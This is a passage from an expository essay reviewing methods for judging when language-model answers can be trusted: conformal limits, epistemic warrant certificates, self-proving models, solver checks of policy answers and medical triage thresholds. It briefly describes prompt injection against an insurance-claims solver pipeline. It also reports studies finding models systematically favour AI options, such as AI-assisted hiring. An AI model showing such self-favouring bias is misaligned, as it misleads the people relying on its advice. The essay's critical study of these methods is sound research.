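Labelled examples can be used to turn a score into a limit on the error rate, as in conformal prediction, but they can't separate answers that have the same score. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. For 600 of the questions, the semantic entropy is 0, and 30 of those answers are wrong. Even if the score ranks all the other answers perfectly, giving an overall AUROC of about 0.90, the strictest cutoff, which accepts only the answers with an entropy of 0, still leaves an error rate of 5%. If errors are so harmful that the system should answer only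 when it is at least 99% likely to be right, a system that uses only this score has to decline all 1,000 questions.

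## Measures for questions without an answer key

Calculating an AUROC or a conformal cutoff requires answers that have been marked right or wrong. For many professional questions, no one can mark the answers with authority because the experts disagree. In HealthBench, a collection of health conversations for testing language models, physicians decided whether a model's reply met a stated criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these decisions and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases, although most cases had only two physicians.

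Physicians disagree partly because information is missing. They disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% where only the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was. But these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and neither the medical specialty nor the leniency of individual physicians explains much of the rest. Some of it may be chance, but no physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much.

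Other questions have more than one acceptable answer, but the usual answer key records only one. Suppose ten raters must say whether a reply is helpful. All ten think "yes" and "no" are both reasonable, but they have to pick one, and seven pick "yes". The key then contains "yes", and the test counts "no" as an error, though every rater would have accepted it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that raters select every answer they find reasonable. The researchers compared five commercial language models as judges of toxic comments. The judge that looked best by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one their method selected.

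Two recently proposed measures are meant to work without an answer key. One scores an answer on several qualities, and the other tests whether a recommendation stays the same when the question changes.

### The trust index

Rug, Böhmer and Pfattheicher, who work at the Munich company iteratec, introduce the trust index in *From Logic to Language* (2025). They name law and medicine among the fields that need clear standards for a good solution. The paper first distinguishes formal problems from natural-language problems. A formal problem, such as sorting a list, has defined inputs and outputs and explicit rules that lead from one to the other, so anyone can verify the result. A natural-language problem, such as how to improve a team's morale, has unclear goals or incomplete rules and depends on context or personal judgment. Some problems are both. For example, "Sort this list of numbers" doesn't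 specify ascending or descending order, so someone has to interpret the request before a program can check the result.

The distinction between formal solutions, which are right or wrong, and natural-language solutions, which are more or less adequate, is useful but too sharp for the patient with chest pain. Hers is a natural-language problem because no explicit rule leads from her message to the right advice. But the question of whether she can safely wait until Monday still has a true answer, and her condition may reveal it before then.

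The trust index, *Q*, gives a solution a score between 0 and 1 for each quality that matters. For an email telling employees about a possible merger, the qualities might be clarity, reassurance and professionalism. A clear but alarming draft might score (0.9, 0.2, 0.9), and a vague but reassuring one (0.4, 0.8, 0.7). A solution to a formal problem gets a single score, either 0 or 1.

People or language models supply the subjective scores, which vary between judges and between drafts. A solution is "good enough" if, for every quality, its average score meets a set minimum and the variance doesn't exceed a set maximum. To set these limits, people review a batch of solutions and approve some of them. If they aren't satisfied overall, the developers revise the model's instructions and try again. Once they are satisfied, the lowest average score among the approved solutions becomes the minimum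 for each quality, and the highest variance becomes the maximum.

Rug and colleagues call these values conservative, but they can admit solutions worse than any that people approved. If people approve both drafts of the email, the thresholds are 0.4 for clarity, 0.2 for reassurance and 0.7 for professionalism. A third draft as vague as the second and as alarming as the first scores (0.4, 0.2, 0.7) and passes. Each further approval can only lower the thresholds or leave them unchanged.

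### Whether any component measures correctness

Rug and colleagues mention factuality, clarity, safety and emotional tone as possible components of the index, but define only two new ones in detail. The first, normalized bi-semantic entropy, extends semantic entropy to several wordings of the same question. A program collects answers to every wording, sorts them into *M* categories by meaning and divides the entropy of the categories' shares by log *M*. The result is 0 if the answers all fall in one category and 1 if they are spread evenly. For factual questions, the component is 1 minus this value. For creative tasks, it can be the value itself, since variety is welcome.

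Pooling the answers to different wordings of a question can reveal inconsistency that semantic entropy misses. Suppose a model always answers "yes" to "Can my chest pain wait until Monday?" but always recommends going to hospital when asked "Should I go to hospital about my chest pain?" The answers to each wording have a semantic entropy of 0, but the pooled answers have a normalized bi-semantic entropy of 1.

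The score also depends on how many categories the analyst lists. For the 70–20–10 split of the patient's ten replies, the component is 0.27 if the analyst lists three categories and 0.42 if the analyst adds a fourth that no reply falls into. A model that gives the same false answer to every wording scores 1 with either list.

The second component, emotional valence, scores how an answer makes a reader feel, from 0 for undesirable states such as scared or offended to 1 for desirable ones such as safe or inspired. Rug and colleagues average it over a population and use its variance to show how polarizing the answer is. They write that maximizing the average is a desirable strategy for an aligned AI system. This could be dangerous in medicine. "You can wait until Monday" may make the patient feel safe, while "go to hospital now" will probably scare her, so the first reply scores higher even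 if she is having a heart attack.

Only factuality would measure correctness, and Rug and colleagues suggest assessing it against a knowledge base. This can show whether a legal case exists, but it doesn't work for questions that no knowledge base answers, and those are the questions the index was supposed to help with.

Rug and colleagues present their work as mainly theoretical and their software as a toy. In it, a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, simulates users who rate their happiness with each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers cite work in which simulated users matched real people well, but warn developers to check the match for their own application. Model ratings can also be inconsistent. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 models as judges without reference answers. When a judge rated the same response ten times, at least one rating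 in five differed from its most frequent one.

The index is still a reasonable checklist because it requires a developer to write down which qualities matter and how much of each is enough, but it provides no evidence that a particular piece of advice is right.

### Epistemic warrant

In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) ask the narrower question of how widely a recommendation holds. They take the word "warrant" from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who used it for the quality that turns a true belief into knowledge when there is enough of it. They also draw on philosophers who hold that a belief is more secure if it would remain true in a wider range of similar circumstances.

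Their theory covers choices between two options in a stated context. A refinement is a more specific case within that context, and an extension is a broader or related context outside it. If the context is managers, human-resources managers are a refinement and employees are an extension. The four levels of epistemic warrant are:

- **No Warrant:** the recommendation has no support in the stated context.
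- **Conditional Warrant:** it has support there, but not in some reasonable refinement.
- **Basic Warrant:** it has support there and in every reasonable refinement, but not in some reasonable extension.
- **Strong Warrant:** it has support there, in every reasonable refinement and in every reasonable extension.

Nobody can observe warrant directly, so Vardi and Sedoc estimate it from a model's behaviour using a reliance certificate, which records how often the model's recommendation changes in four tiers of tests. The examples use a question from their paper, "Is a laptop or a tablet preferable for college students?"

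| Tier | What changes | Example | Level if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing | The same question again | No Warrant |
| T1 | The wording, but not the decision | "Is a tablet or a laptop preferable for college students?" | No Warrant |
| T2 | The context becomes narrower | Engineering students | Conditional Warrant |
| T3 | The context becomes broader or shifts | High-school students | Basic Warrant |

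The first tier a recommendation fails determines its level, and passing later tiers can't raise it. A recommendation that passes all four tiers gets Strong Warrant.

### One recommendation through four tiers

Suppose a model recommends a laptop. For T0, a program repeats the question ten more times with random sampling, and the model passes by answering "laptop" each time. For T1, the program reverses the order of the options, asks which is worse instead of which is preferable, does both at once, and replaces "college" with "university". The model also passes T1, answering "tablet" when asked which is worse, as it should.

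For T2, a second language model writes eight narrower versions of the question. The first model recommends a laptop for students of engineering, law and five other subjects, but a tablet for students of illustration. T3 uses eight versions about other groups, and the first model recommends a tablet for two of them, including children in nursery school. The certificate therefore records 0 changes in 10 tests, 0 in 4, 1 in 8 for T2 and 2 in 8 for T3.

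The recommendation gets Conditional Warrant because illustration students are an exception to it. The exception matters to an art school, but a college buying for its engineers can disregard it. Without the exception, the level would be Basic, and the college would only need to avoid applying the recommendation to nursery schools.

This is more useful than a single confidence score because the user learns what to find out next. If the patient asks whether to go to hospital or wait, and the recommendation changes for pain that spreads to the arm, she knows which detail matters. The test also fits Borgohain and Mariathas's findings on missing information and disagreement. However, it helps her only if one of the eight refinements covers her symptoms. Vardi and Sedoc suggest that organisations add refinements from their own knowledge of the field.

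### How the certificate performed

Vardi and Sedoc took 22 topics from collections of real chatbot conversations and wrote 100 two-option questions on them. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the T1 to T3 versions, and seven models answered them.

In the first check, eighteen people compared 24 of these versions with the original questions to test whether the versions belonged in their tiers. A majority chose the intended relationship for 23. Agreement on individual ratings was highest for T2, at 97.9%, and lowest for T3, at 72.2%.

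A second check used 40 other questions whose levels were set in advance, ten for each level. Experts in various fields wrote half of them, and Vardi and Sedoc wrote the other half, which experts then reviewed. The levels are numbered from 0 to 3, so a perfect certificate would average 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the four groups, respectively.

| Model | No Warrant | Conditional | Basic | Strong | Exact matches |
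|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 52.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 40.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 30.0% |

A statistical test supported the expected order for every model except GPT-4.1 nano, which gave No Warrant to 36 of the 40 questions. This is good evidence that the levels mean something, but much weaker evidence that any one certificate is right. Always answering "No Warrant" would match 25% of the levels, and even the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was wrong on 16 of the 40 questions. Its levels for the ten questions that deserved No Warrant add up to 3, so it gave between one and three of them too high a level, which is the dangerous kind of error.

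For the 30 questions above No Warrant, the experts had also named the better option. Whenever a model's certificate for one of these questions was above No Warrant, the model had recommended the option the experts preferred. This is the most encouraging result, and the only part of the validation that compares the models' advice with an expert's answer. But it covers few questions, all of which an expert was willing to answer in advance.

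For the original 100 questions, Vardi and Sedoc compared the certificates with human agreement. They gave each question to 20 to 22 people and measured consensus as the difference between the two sides divided by the total, so a 15–5 split gives 0.5. Higher certificate levels went with more consensus for all seven models. The correlations were 0.37 to 0.59 for six of them, while Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.15, which could be chance. When a different model wrote the test questions under revised instructions, the correlations were 0.28 to 0.44 for the six models in that comparison.

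Most of this relationship comes from T0 to T2. Adding T3 didn't significantly improve the prediction of consensus for any model, perhaps because few recommendations reached Basic Warrant. This part of the study therefore provides little support for the distinction between Basic and Strong.

The certificate also differs from a model's stated confidence. Vardi and Sedoc asked models whether a musician should prefer to sell 100 tickets at a 100-seat venue or 750 at a 1,000-seat venue. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini each reported 100% confidence, but their recommendations changed under both T0 and T1. A user would be right to ignore advice that depends on the order of the options.

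### Two undefined words

The theory leaves both "support" and "reasonable" undefined. Vardi and Sedoc reply that philosophers do the same. For example, Timothy Williamson relies on "close" possibilities without defining closeness, and David Lewis gave no exact measure of how similar two possible situations are. Vardi and Sedoc also require people to decide whether a variation is reasonable without looking at whether it changes the recommendation.

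The requirement is sensible, but the comparison with philosophy is limited because a certificate has to assign each recommendation one level, while a philosopher can leave a word open and discuss the hard cases. If nursery schools count as a reasonable extension of colleges, the laptop recommendation can't get Strong Warrant. Almost any recommendation also fails in some unusual refinement, such as a student who can't use a keyboard, so its level depends on which refinements count. Claude Haiku 4.5 decided this in the experiments, and nobody screened its T2 and T3 questions.

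A certificate is also based on only a sample of the possible tests. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that running too few tests can make the level too high but never too low. If 5% of the reasonable refinements would reverse a recommendation, there is a 66% chance (0.95⁸) that eight chosen at random would all miss the problem. A model that gives the same answer only 90% of the time has a 35% chance of passing ten repetitions.

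"Support" raises a different problem because it is undefined. Warrant is supposed to be a property of the recommendation, whichever model tests it, but the certificates vary greatly between models. Llama 3.1 8B gave No Warrant to 81 of the 100 questions, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave it to 25. When asked whether labour costs or schedule delays matter more in estimating a project's cost, the seven models' certificates covered all four levels. Vardi and Sedoc attribute such differences to model error, noting that the more capable models came closer to the experts' levels. But without a definition of support, nobody can tell which of the seven certificates for the project is correct.

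### Human agreement as a substitute

The argument for using human consensus is that people who answer the laptop question may be imagining different students, and this source of disagreement disappears if the recommendation holds for all of those students. Vardi and Sedoc distinguish consensus from warrant and expect the two to correlate only imperfectly. They also used response times to check whether hard questions explained the result, and the relationship barely weakened.

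But consensus can be a poor guide even to easy facts. People split 14 to 8 on whether coal or solar has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy. Coal does far more damage, and five of the seven models gave their recommendation Basic Warrant. Consensus was low because some people didn't know this fact, so a certificate that matched the consensus more closely would have been worse.

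The forced choice adds to the problem that Guerdan and colleagues describe. A 20–2 vote might mean that nearly everyone rejects the losing option, or that everyone finds both acceptable and most lean slightly toward the same one. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so a model may give steady answers where popular opinion is steady. The correlation with consensus would then partly measure shared opinion, which can be wrong.

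### A bias that passes every tier

T1 can detect a model that prefers whichever option comes first, but none of the tiers can detect a model that prefers the same option in every context for a bad reason. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models repeatedly put AI first when asked what to study, what to invest in or which job to pursue. *BiasLab* (2026) found a uniform preference for AI-assisted hiring and warns organisations against relying on a model's advice about whether to adopt it. If an employer asked whether people or an AI system should screen job applications, a model with this bias might choose the AI system every time, however the question was worded, for nurses, managers and employees in general. Its recommendation would then get Strong Warrant.

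Vardi and Sedoc recognise this danger and describe a "stubborn" model that gives Strong Warrant to everything. They recommend testing a model on varied questions before using it, and rejecting it if its levels are uniformly high or low. This would catch a model stubborn about everything, but not one biased only about hiring. GPT-5.6 Sol's 100 certificates were well spread, with 25 at No Warrant, 26 at Conditional, 13 at Basic and 36 at Strong. A bias on one topic would hardly change those totals.

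More capable models may make fewer systematic errors, as they also suggest, but the errors that remain can be harder to detect by asking another model. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the usual formula for correlated votes, the three together provide as much evidence as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. An employer who gets Strong Warrant from all three companies' models therefore has much less reassurance than three independent certificates would give.

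Vardi and Sedoc don't offer the certificate as a rule for when to act. They say the same level of warrant might be enough for a low-stakes, reversible decision but not for one that is high-stakes or hard to undo. The answering threshold requires a probability, which no level of warrant supplies.

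## Answers that a program can check by proof

Proof checking is the only approach that can certify an individual output. The model supplies an answer and a proof, and a small program called a verifier checks the proof. The user has to trust the verifier but not the model, and nobody has to estimate how likely the answer is to be correct.

A program can check an answer by proof only if there is a formal specification of what counts as correct. For example, the greatest common divisor of two numbers is specified as the largest number that divides both. Suppose a model outputs 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, with the multipliers 1 and −1 as proof. The verifier calculates 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53 and confirms that 53 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, so no common divisor can be larger.

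If the model's answer were 51, the verifier would reject it because 51 doesn't divide 212. The number 1 divides both numbers, but to prove that it is the greatest common divisor, the model would need multipliers that give a total of 1. None exist, because every such total is a multiple of 53.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it rejects every false answer, whatever proof comes with it. It is complete if every true answer has a proof that the verifier accepts. A useful verifier needs both properties, because it could be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything.

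Some verifiers ask questions and accept a small risk of error. Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She hides them, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess. His chance of guessing right 20 times in a row, called the soundness error, is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

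Interactive proofs of this kind exist for a very wide range of problems, including many that no one knows how to solve quickly. They can't be used for the patient with chest pain because there is no formal specification of a correct answer, not because the computation is too hard.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the theory also assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly. A person reading a model's explanation doesn't do that. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations increased people's reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones.

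### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, define a self-proving model as one that usually gives a correct answer and convinces a fixed verifier of it. If the verifier accepts a share *β* of the model's answers and has a soundness error of *s*, then

share of answers that are correct ≥ *β* − *s*.

The share *β* is an average over some population of questions, so it may fall if the questions change. Soundness holds for every question and every model, including one designed with full knowledge of the verifier. A change in the questions could therefore leave more answers without an accepted proof, but it wouldn't make the verifier less sound. Statistical guarantees based on labelled examples can fail when the questions change.

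A small soundness error can matter if the model is usually wrong. Suppose the soundness error *s* is 1%, and a model proves one answer in 100 and gets the other 99 wrong. The verifier may accept about one of those 99, so about half of the accepted answers would be wrong. Repeating the check with fresh random questions reduces this risk. For the greatest common divisor, *s* is zero.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea by training a model with 6.3 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to find greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000. In transcript learning, they trained it on examples of correct answers with valid proofs. In annotated transcript learning, the examples also included intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to compute the answer. They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when the verifier accepts its proof.

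| Training | Correct | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Per 1,000 questions, the model trained on answers alone makes about two errors, but the user can't tell which two. The annotated model makes about 14 errors, and the verifier rejects all of them, along with about 26 correct answers that lack a valid proof. The user gets about 960 answers that are certainly correct and about 40 that need another method.

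The reinforcement learning result is hard to interpret because the paper gives the starting rate of proved answers as 40%, 48% and 60.3% in different places. The run also took more than a month. Copying Euclid's algorithm doesn't fully explain the annotated models' performance, because they proved some answers that require more steps than their training examples showed.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to produce proofs, but this task doesn't need a language model because Euclid's algorithm does it perfectly. The approach is more valuable when answers are hard to find and easy to check. Amit and colleagues' methods also need a separate model for each kind of problem and a verifier that people have written and proved sound.

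Buyers should check what a proof establishes. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) mentions "proofs of inference", which certify that an output came from a particular model. A hospital could use one to confirm that its supplier hadn't substituted a cheaper model, but the advice could still be wrong.

### A benefits rule in logic

Many official rules look easy to formalise. Suppose a person qualifies for a benefit if she has been resident for at least five years and earns less than $20,000 a year. In logic, for every person *x*:

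years resident(*x*) ≥ 5 and income(*x*) < 20,000 → qualifies(*x*).

An applicant states that she has been resident for six years and earns $18,000, and a chatbot tells her she qualifies. A program can check this answer with an SMT solver, which works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The program gives the solver the rule, her two facts and the statement "she does not qualify". Her facts meet both of the rule's conditions, so the rule implies that she qualifies, which contradicts the added statement. Because the four statements can't all be true, the chatbot's answer follows from the rule and the facts.

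The result can depend on how a single word is translated. In everyday English, "if" often means "if and only if", but the formula above does not cover people who fail a condition.

| Stated facts | Chatbot's answer | Rule read as "if" | Rule read as "if and only if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years, $18,000 | Qualifies | Proved | Proved |
| 6 years, $25,000 | Does not qualify | Undecided | Proved |
| 3 years, $18,000 | Qualifies | Undecided | Disproved |
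| 6 years, income not stated | Qualifies | Undecided | Undecided |

"Resident" is harder to translate. Suppose the applicant kept her address for all six years but spent eight months of the third year abroad. If residence means having a registered address, she has six years. If a long absence restarts the count, she has little more than three. Under the "if and only if" reading, the solver can prove that she qualifies with one definition and that she doesn't with the other. Both proofs are valid, and only someone with authority over the rule can decide which definition applies. (Terms such as "reasonable", which the law leaves open on purpose, are harder still.)

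The solver also doesn't check whether she reported her income correctly. If she left out $4,000 from a second job, her true income is $22,000 and she doesn't qualify. The proof shows only that she qualifies if the translation is right and her statements are true.

### Checking the translation

Language models can translate rules into logic much faster than people can, but they often make mistakes. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) train models to write logic programs and correct them using a solver's feedback. They warn that success with the solver doesn't guarantee that the program means the same as the original text.

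One remedy is to translate the sentence a second time, independently. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses a solver to test whether a language model's formula is logically equivalent to one that a conventional program derives from the sentence's structure. This can catch a misplaced "not" or "every", but it can't reveal what an agency means by "resident", because the sentence doesn't contain that information.

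*interwhen* (2026) has a language model turn a written policy into a specification, then write a verifier and a proof that the verifier matches the specification. The proof rules out some programming errors, but if the model left an exception out of the specification, the verifier will omit it too. Specifications that people write can also have gaps. For example, if a specification for sorting a list requires only that the output be in ascending order, it would accept an empty list as the answer to every request.

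When a language model does the logic itself instead of using a solver, its answers carry no logical guarantee. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that this approach gave the highest accuracy for several models in tests on legal reasoning, while the real solver was the most cautious. But the models' conclusions differed from the solver's even when they worked from the same formulas. *Position* (2026), which argues for symbolic checking, likewise distinguishes between using a language model to translate for a sound checker and using one as the checker, which makes soundness a matter of probability.

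### Amazon's policy checker

Amazon Web Services sells a system called Automated Reasoning checks, or ARc, which checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policies. An, Bayless and colleagues, most of whom work for Amazon, describe how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

Language models first split the policy into passages and translate each into logical rules, which software merges into one set. Several language models then separately translate each answer into premises and a conclusion, and a solver tests whether their translations agree. By default, ARc gives a verdict only if all the translations agree. The solver then checks the conclusion against the policy. If the policy doesn't determine whether the answer is right, ARc shows one scenario in which it is right and another in which it is wrong.

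For example, a visitor over 65 with $35.40 asks whether she can enter a park in low season, and a chatbot says no. The low-season fee is $37.50. Her 40% discount reduces it to $22.50, a $10 processing fee raises it to $32.50, and 10% tax brings it to $35.75, which is 35 cents more than she has. But the policy also lets her buy $1 credits for 60 cents each if she accepts a smaller discount of 25%, which makes the fee $38.125 including processing. She buys 15 credits for $9 and pays the other $23.125 in cash, for a total of $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, which she can afford. ARc found this scenario, but two Claude models wrongly approved the chatbot's answer.

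An and colleagues compared ARc with language models acting as judges on 1,689 statements, of which 1,131 followed from a policy and 558 didn't.

| Method | True statements approved | False statements approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Three language models agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |
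| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

ARc with three translations has a reported soundness of 99.4%, where soundness is 1 minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals (1 − 10/1,689). By this definition, a system that approved nothing would be 100% sound. For someone who has just received an approval, the share of approvals that were wrong matters more, and it was 5.6% (10 of 179). At that rate, relying on an approved answer is justified only if an error does less than about 17 times as much harm as a correct answer does good (169/10).

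Requiring agreement reduces wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but ARc then approves only 15% of the true statements. Sonnet approves 55% of them, and the share of its approvals that are wrong is less than two percentage points higher than ARc's. Since the solver's logic is sound, ARc's ten wrong approvals presumably come from bad translations or errors in the test's labels.

ARc lets experts review the translated policy before anyone uses it. They can read the rules in structured English, write test questions, or judge cases that the solver generates. This review is optional, and An and colleagues concede that many interacting rules are difficult to read.

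### How much human correction helps

An insurance experiment gives a rough idea of how useful such a review is. In *ATA*, Peer and Stabinger (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate insurance terms of 20 to 50 pages into logic. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted the facts from each customer's claim, and a solver decided whether the terms covered it.

On travel insurance, the system decided 72.9% of claims correctly, compared with 65.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoning by itself. On dental insurance, the system scored 88.6%, slightly below the model's 91.5%. The researchers then compared each travel rule with its translation and corrected the mistakes by hand, without looking at the test claims, which raised accuracy on travel insurance to 87.2%. Adding missing clauses, adding missing concepts and clarifying vague definitions each contributed a little under 5 points.

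Human review therefore made a large difference, but about one travel claim in eight still got the wrong decision. The evidence is also limited, because Peer and Stabinger work for the company that developed the system, made the corrections themselves and can't publish the claims. The system gave the same decision every time it processed the same claim, which makes errors easier to trace but doesn't prevent them.

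Peer and Stabinger's system also treats a claim as not covered whenever the solver can't prove that it is covered. In the benefits example, this would turn every "undecided" into a refusal. Peer and Stabinger note that customers often write claims under stress and leave information out, so the system may refuse someone because of a missing sentence. They describe the system as immune to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to a model in the text it reads. A customer can't rewrite the insurance rules this way, but Peer and Stabinger acknowledge that an attacker could alter the facts that reach the solver.

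### Deriving trust by rule

Logicians have also written rules for trust itself. Pezlar (2026), in *Computational trust as intuitionistic knowledge*, starts with two. The first is that it is reasonable to trust a statement someone has verified. The second is that a person who trusts A may also trust B if verifying A would be enough to justify trusting B. For example, someone who trusts a navigation program can trust a delivery schedule built on its routes without testing the program again.

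Pezlar's rules don't allow anyone to infer from their trust in a statement that it is true. This fits ordinary trust, which can be misplaced. The rules also imply that someone who trusts A and trusts B may trust "A and B", because verifications of A and of B together verify "A and B", and the rule for extending trust applies even when the person no longer has access to them.

Trust in this logic isn't a probability. *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) describes an earlier logic, TPTND, that does use probabilities. TPTND treats a program as trustworthy if the frequency of its outputs is close enough to an expected value. For example, if 60% of a group of loan applicants should be approved and the permitted gap is 5 percentage points, a program that approves 63% passes. But it could still choose the wrong people, so passing doesn't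 certify any one decision.

Ceragioli and Primiero study when a retrained or modified copy of a trusted system deserves the same trust. Small differences can add up. If each version may differ from the previous one by up to 5 points, the second new version can differ from the original by up to 10.

The rule for combining trusted statements has a similar problem if "trust" means "at least 90% likely to be true". Suppose the applicant's residence and income records are each 90% likely to be correct. If their errors are independent, both records are correct with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is below the threshold. The probability is 0.80 if the errors never occur together and 0.90 if they always do. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem the lottery paradox. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket is 99.9% likely to lose, but there is no chance that they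 all lose.

Pezlar's theorem is correct for his notion of trust, but applying it to confidence scores would be a mistake. A safe rule for probabilities is to add up the risks. If A and B each have at most a 5% chance of being false, then both are true with a probability of at least 90%, whether or not their errors are related. The same rule applies to the facts behind a proof. If a benefits decision depends on ten facts, each 99% likely to be correct, the rule guarantees only a 90% chance that they are all correct, even if the translation and the proof are perfect. To guarantee 99%, the agency would need each fact to be 99.9% likely to be correct.

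## Medicine: triage advice and clinical questions

No rulebook can tell a solver whether the patient with chest pain can wait until Monday. She can still decide sensibly if she has a probability and some idea of the harm on each side. Suppose that missing an emergency does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary visit to hospital. By the formula for the answering threshold, with *L* = 20 and a hospital visit in place of abstaining, advice to stay at home is justified only if the probability that she has no emergency is above

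20/(1 + 20) = 20/21, or about 95.2%.

The patient should go to hospital if the chance of an emergency is above about 4.8%. Among patients just above that level, about 20 of every 21 will turn out not to have needed to go, but sending them was still right. So a chatbot that sends many healthy people to hospital isn't necessarily giving bad advice.

The threshold depends on the assumed ratio of 20. A ratio of 5 would give 83.3%, and a ratio of 100 would give 99.0%. The threshold also depends on the available options. Suppose she could also see a doctor tomorrow, which does half the harm of staying at home if she has an emergency (10) and little harm if she doesn't (0.3). Staying at home is then the best advice only if the risk of an emergency is below 2.9%. Between 2.9% and 6.5% she should see the doctor tomorrow, and above 6.5% she should go to hospital.

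### Missed emergencies and safe advice

Tests of triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, usually report how many emergencies a system misses. The threshold applies instead to the share of people told to stay at home who have an emergency.

Suppose 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 users have an emergency, and the chatbot tells half of those 50 and 60% of the other 950 to stay at home. Of the 595 people it tells to stay at home, 25 (4.2%) have an emergency. That is within the limit of 4.8%, even though the chatbot misses half of the emergencies.

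The result looks good only because emergencies are rare among the users. A program that told all 1,000 to stay at home would give the wrong advice to 5% of them, barely over the limit. An average error rate of 4.2% therefore doesn't justify telling this patient to stay at home if people with her symptoms are at higher risk.

### Which formal account could supply the probability

The theorems about unavoidable errors don't give the probability that a model's answer to a particular patient is wrong. The other accounts provide some information, but each is less reliable when the disease is rare, the patient's history is incomplete or medical guidelines have changed.

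| Account | What it provides | Rare disease | Missing history | New guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | An average limit on errors | Too few labelled cases to affect the cutoff | Averages over everyone who sends a similar message | Old labels may be wrong |
| Multicalibration | A probability for a group | Group too small for an estimate | Same problem | Same problem |
| Semantic entropy | A ranking by risk | Replies may agree on a common illness | Replies may agree because they all lack the same fact | Replies may agree on outdated advice |
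| Reliance certificate | A level of support | Helps only if a test question covers the disease | Can show which detail would change the advice | Outdated advice can pass |
| Proof checking | Proof that advice follows from a guideline | Works only if the guideline covers it | "Undecided" if a rule needs the missing fact | Someone must rewrite the rules |

Multicalibration comes closest to a formal theory of when triage advice is trustworthy. A hospital could group patients by age and symptoms and record how many in each group had an emergency. If it follows 62 randomly chosen members of a group and none has an emergency, it can be 95% confident that the group's risk is below 4.8%, because at that risk, a sample of 62 would contain no emergencies less than 5% of the time. Finding 62 patients is feasible for common complaints. For a condition behind one message in 10,000, the hospital would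 need about 620,000 messages.

Agreement between replies can't replace this probability. If seven of ten replies send the patient to hospital, that doesn't mean her chance of an emergency is 70%. Even if her risk is 10%, a good model should send her to hospital in all ten replies. Trained confidence estimators did little better. In the benchmark of reasoning models, accuracy on medical questions barely rose with reported confidence. The conformal experiment on health questions limited unsupported claims, not missed emergencies.

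### A calibrated probability for an incomplete message

Missing history is a problem even for a perfectly calibrated system. Suppose 1,000 people send the same message about chest pain and 30 of them have an emergency. The risk given the message is 3%, so with only the two original options, the system should tell all 1,000 to stay at home.

But 100 of the 1,000 have pain spreading to the arm that they didn't mention, and they account for 20 of the 30 emergencies. Their risk is 20%, while everyone else's is about 1.1%. The system's 3% is correct on average for people who send this message, but too low for those with arm pain and too high for the rest.

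Asking about the arm would greatly reduce the harm. If an unnecessary visit counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency as 20, telling everyone to stay at home does 600 units of harm. If the system asks the question and sends those 100 people to hospital, the total falls to 280, with 80 units from unnecessary visits and 200 from the ten emergencies it still misses. None of the guarantees above requires a chatbot to ask that question, although the reliance certificate could help a developer find it.

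Exams hide this problem because the examiner chooses the facts given in each question. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) report a pronounced gap between models' exam scores and their accuracy on clinical decisions drawn from hospital data.

### ChatGPT Health and two emergencies

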